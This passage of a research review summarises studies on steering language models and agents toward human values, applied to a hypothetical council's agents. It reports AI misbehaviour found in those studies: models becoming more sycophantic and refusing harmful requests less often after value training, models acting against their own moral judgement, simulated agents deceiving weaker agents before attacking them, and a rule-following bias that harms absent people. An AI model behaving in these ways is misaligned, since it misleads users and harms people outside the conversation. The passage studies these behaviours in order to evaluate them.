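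Kim and colleagues found that combining values was harder. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one and neglect the other. When the instructions combined five values, one strongly positive, two slightly positive and two negative, the strongly positive value largely determined the result. Support for the negative values usually weakened but did not become opposition. Conformity could even fall when the instructions asked for a little of it and a lot of universalism. Most of a resident's values carry such lesser weights, so an agent steered this way might represent the resident's first priority and lose much of the rest.

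Each value also has its own scoring scale. A reply that scores 6 for both landscape and thrift does not necessarily give them equal weight, so the council could not copy residents' weights directly into the instructions.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey responses, to build a value profile for each of 22 demographic groups. They then gave a model a group's profile and asked it to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. Compared with only naming the group, providing the profile raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but dropped from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional ones. The profiles therefore contain some useful information about what these groups think, though a model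 that correctly predicts a group's most common answer can still be wrong about most of its members.

### What else changes when a value is trained in

Training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 15 values, one value at a time. They began with four public datasets in which people or language models had marked one of two replies as better. They used a language model to list the values in each reply and kept the pairs where only one reply expressed the target value. They then trained the eight models to prefer that reply, even if the dataset had marked it as worse.

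As a test, the models responded to 6,360 requests about political issues. The table shows how often the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Unchanged | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
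| Mistral Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

For the three Instruct models, an explicit instruction produced most of the effect, and training added a few points. The amount of training data did not determine how often a value appeared in replies. With both methods and the standard training setting, justice appeared in about 50% of replies after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after 15,758. These percentages may overstate how well the method works, because the same language model chose the training examples and checked the results. Human annotators who reviewed samples of the preferred replies confirmed the target value in 77% of them overall, but in only 38% for empathy.

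Some side effects were harmless or even welcome. Models trained on justice also expressed fairness, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. But models trained on any of the 15 values became more validating towards users, which could make an agent less willing to tell a resident that a plan is bad. Arora and colleagues also told the models to do harmful things. Training on empathy, honesty or legality increased refusals, while training on deception or violence reduced them. Surprisingly, training on creativity reduced refusals more than training on deception or violence did.

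If developers could predict such effects before training, they could avoid some of them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution of the AI company Anthropic, which describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on all 66. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

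Suppose a model scores *a* for acting on privacy before it is trained on honesty and *b* afterwards. If the score rises, the effect is (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If it falls, the effect is (*b* − *a*) / *a*. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar the two values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method, which reached 0.45, gave a model examples of replies that support or oppose a value and recorded the difference in its activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Even ordinary text embeddings predicted much better when they came from such examples instead of from descriptions. Two values that look unrelated in a written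 list may therefore change together in training. A list with examples of what each value means in practice would be more useful to developers than one with only names and definitions.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. They tested whether each version would go along with a message, inserted into the conversation, that went against its values. Versions trained on sets with more similar activations tended to resist better (a correlation of 0.43). It would still be a mistake for developers to prefer a harmonious list for Súdwest-Fryslân. Cost-effectiveness and landscape are both on its list because residents care about both and the two often conflict.

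### Stated values and chosen actions

Several studies have tested whether language models, like people, have a gap between the values they state and the actions they choose. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's research in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. They separately asked the models to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in 14.3% of the 7,392 cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 19.2%, and five other models fell in between.

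The paper's main measure, an F1 score, makes the gap look larger because it counts only how well the models' answers match on the values they reject, which are a minority. The scores range from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks but answered them independently, its answers would conflict in 37.5% of cases. The real answers conflicted less often than that, so they were clearly related.

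Some conflicts may also come from how the researchers turned values into actions. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, rather than always support them. Many people would consider that compatible with loyalty. The same paper has more worrying examples, such as a model that rejected social power at work but then chose to make decisions for the whole team.

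In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared how closely models and people act on the values they report. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four actions that expressed different values among Schwartz's ten. Ten models and 47 people answered questions from this set and filled in a standard value questionnaire. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. An agent could therefore follow a resident's questionnaire answers faithfully and still choose differently from the resident.

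The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A model that follows its defaults will therefore suit some residents much better than others. Instructions can change this to some extent. Four models told to pick the action that best fitted a given value did so 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The models kept most of their ability to recognise a value in an action when they had to choose an action themselves, at least when they could see all the options.

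### Does reasoning close the gap?

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), three of four models followed their stated values less closely when they reasoned before giving advice. For a set of everyday dilemmas, each model first stated which of Schwartz's ten values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. With reasoning, the F1 score for the match between stated values and advice fell from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, from 0.477 to 0.432 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.442 to 0.399 for Qwen3. It rose from 0.477 to 0.498 for Gemini 3 Flash. Random labels would score about 0.3.

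GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. The measure counts silence about a value as neutrality, so a short reply that omits a value the model would otherwise have encouraged lowers the score, just as a neutral discussion of it would. Brevity therefore probably explains some of the mismatch.

Rakshit and colleagues also built a program that compares the values in a text with the stated values and has another model correct the differences. Correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. The program finds values with the same detector the study uses to measure results, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the advice to the detector. Still, the result suggests that a council should check what its agent sends to residents, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

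Reblitz-Richardson's study had 248 scenarios like Dana's, in which money, loyalty or some other pressure favours breaking a moral norm. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct acted against its own judgement in one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, more often than in matched scenarios without the pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap. Reasoning about the stakes before choosing brought both models' choices closer to their judgements.

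The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Dana's case has a few fixed options, one of which is clearly a violation, while advice about a family quarrel can involve ten values in many ways. Also, in Reblitz-Richardson's basic test, the models could reason before judging but not before acting, so letting them reason before acting made the two situations more alike.

In a further test, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying a written approval rule, even though obeying it would harm someone who was not present. If the council told its grants agent to process applications in order of arrival, more reasoning might make the agent stick to that order even when the result was plainly unfair.

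The study did not find the gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, or Tulu 3. The research institute Ai2 made Tulu 3 from the same Llama 3.1 base model that Meta used for its own version. The two versions differ in their later training, so that training must have produced the gap in Meta's version or prevented it in Tulu 3. All of these models are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

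### Values in an agent's actions

Choosing from a menu is very different from carrying out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents that use software tools over many steps. It includes 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. In each task two values conflict, but the agent isn't told this. Psychologists checked every task and its two example solutions, one for each value. A language model then scored the agent's actions against a list of observable behaviours for each value.

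Agents built on different models had similar priorities. On an inventory of 14 everyday values, family loyalty ranked first or second for 10 of the 14 models, and privacy ranked last or second to last for 13 of them. A resident who cares a lot about privacy would need an agent that goes against this tendency. In a separate comparison, the same models ranked values differently when they worked as agents than when they answered multiple-choice versions of the same items. A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do.

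The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affects the values an agent shows. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and found that about a quarter of the scores differed by more than two points between harnesses. By comparison, the models' overall averages on an inventory differed by at most 1.25. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh of ten values in one harness and second in another. The same harness could strengthen a value in one model and weaken it in another. A council that changed the harness after testing its agent would have to test the agent again.

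The researchers then tried to impose a new order on five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. With a prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place. With a skill, which is a package of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 matched the whole order. A random order would get one value right on average, so the prompt did little by this measure, although the target orders were deliberately far from each model's usual order. The comparison favours skills because the 3.7 comes from the best harness for each model, while the prompts ran only in a simpler harness. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harness.

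### Groups of agents

If each resident had their own agent, the agents would also affect each other. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, each agent chose one of three factories to work in and shared its output with the other workers there. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack each other, and any agent that ran out of resources was removed. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time.

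When all the agents valued benevolence or security only weakly, the population quickly collapsed. When they all valued power or stimulation strongly, it stayed low. Weakening the value they placed on tradition, which many cultures prize, made the community more stable, and changes to conformity made almost no difference. The average population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents valued benevolence weakly, and when about three quarters valued power strongly. Values that seem tolerable in one agent could therefore cause a group to fail if enough agents share them.

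A stronger emphasis on power was correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for both). In one exchange without benevolence, an agent sent friendly messages to a weaker one to lower its guard, then attacked. But both values had good and bad sides. Strong benevolence was also correlated with more flattery, and weakening the emphasis on power made the community easier to tip into collapse.

Zhang and colleagues designed the simulation as a stress test, with scarce resources and no police or courts, so benevolence matters more than usual. Agents that negotiate over a town's energy plan would work under rules and could not starve. The exact tipping points also depend on the model. A council should still test such agents together, because tests of single agents would have missed these collapses.

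### Whose values did the studies use?

| Study | Where the values came from |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Existing theories of values, moral foundations, duties and rights |
| Kim and colleagues, OpinionQA | Survey answers from 22 groups of real people |
| Arora and colleagues | Labels that a language model gave to existing replies, from which the researchers chose 15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution |
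| Shen and colleagues | Schwartz's 56 values |
| Huang and colleagues | Schwartz's ten values |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Schwartz's ten values, each of which the model marked as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Each model's own judgements about scenarios that other models wrote |
| Dong and colleagues | 28 psychological inventories |
| Zhang and colleagues | Schwartz's ten values |

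Only the OpinionQA experiment gave models values inferred from real people, and those values described groups, used ready-made categories and guided survey answers instead of actions. The other studies test the last step, from having a value to acting on it. Their failures matter for elicitation, since an agent that loses track of a clearly defined value like benevolence is unlikely to do better with a resident's half-stated concern about the view. Their successes are much weaker evidence, because an agent that reproduces a researcher's chosen order of five values may still serve a person poorly when that person's order has to be estimated, with the errors that brings.

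Huang and colleagues had the data for a direct test, a questionnaire and more than a hundred choices from each of 47 people, but they never gave a model one person's questionnaire and asked it to predict that person's choices. The questionnaires matched people's choices only moderately, so even a model that followed a person's questionnaire perfectly would probably have got many of their choices wrong.
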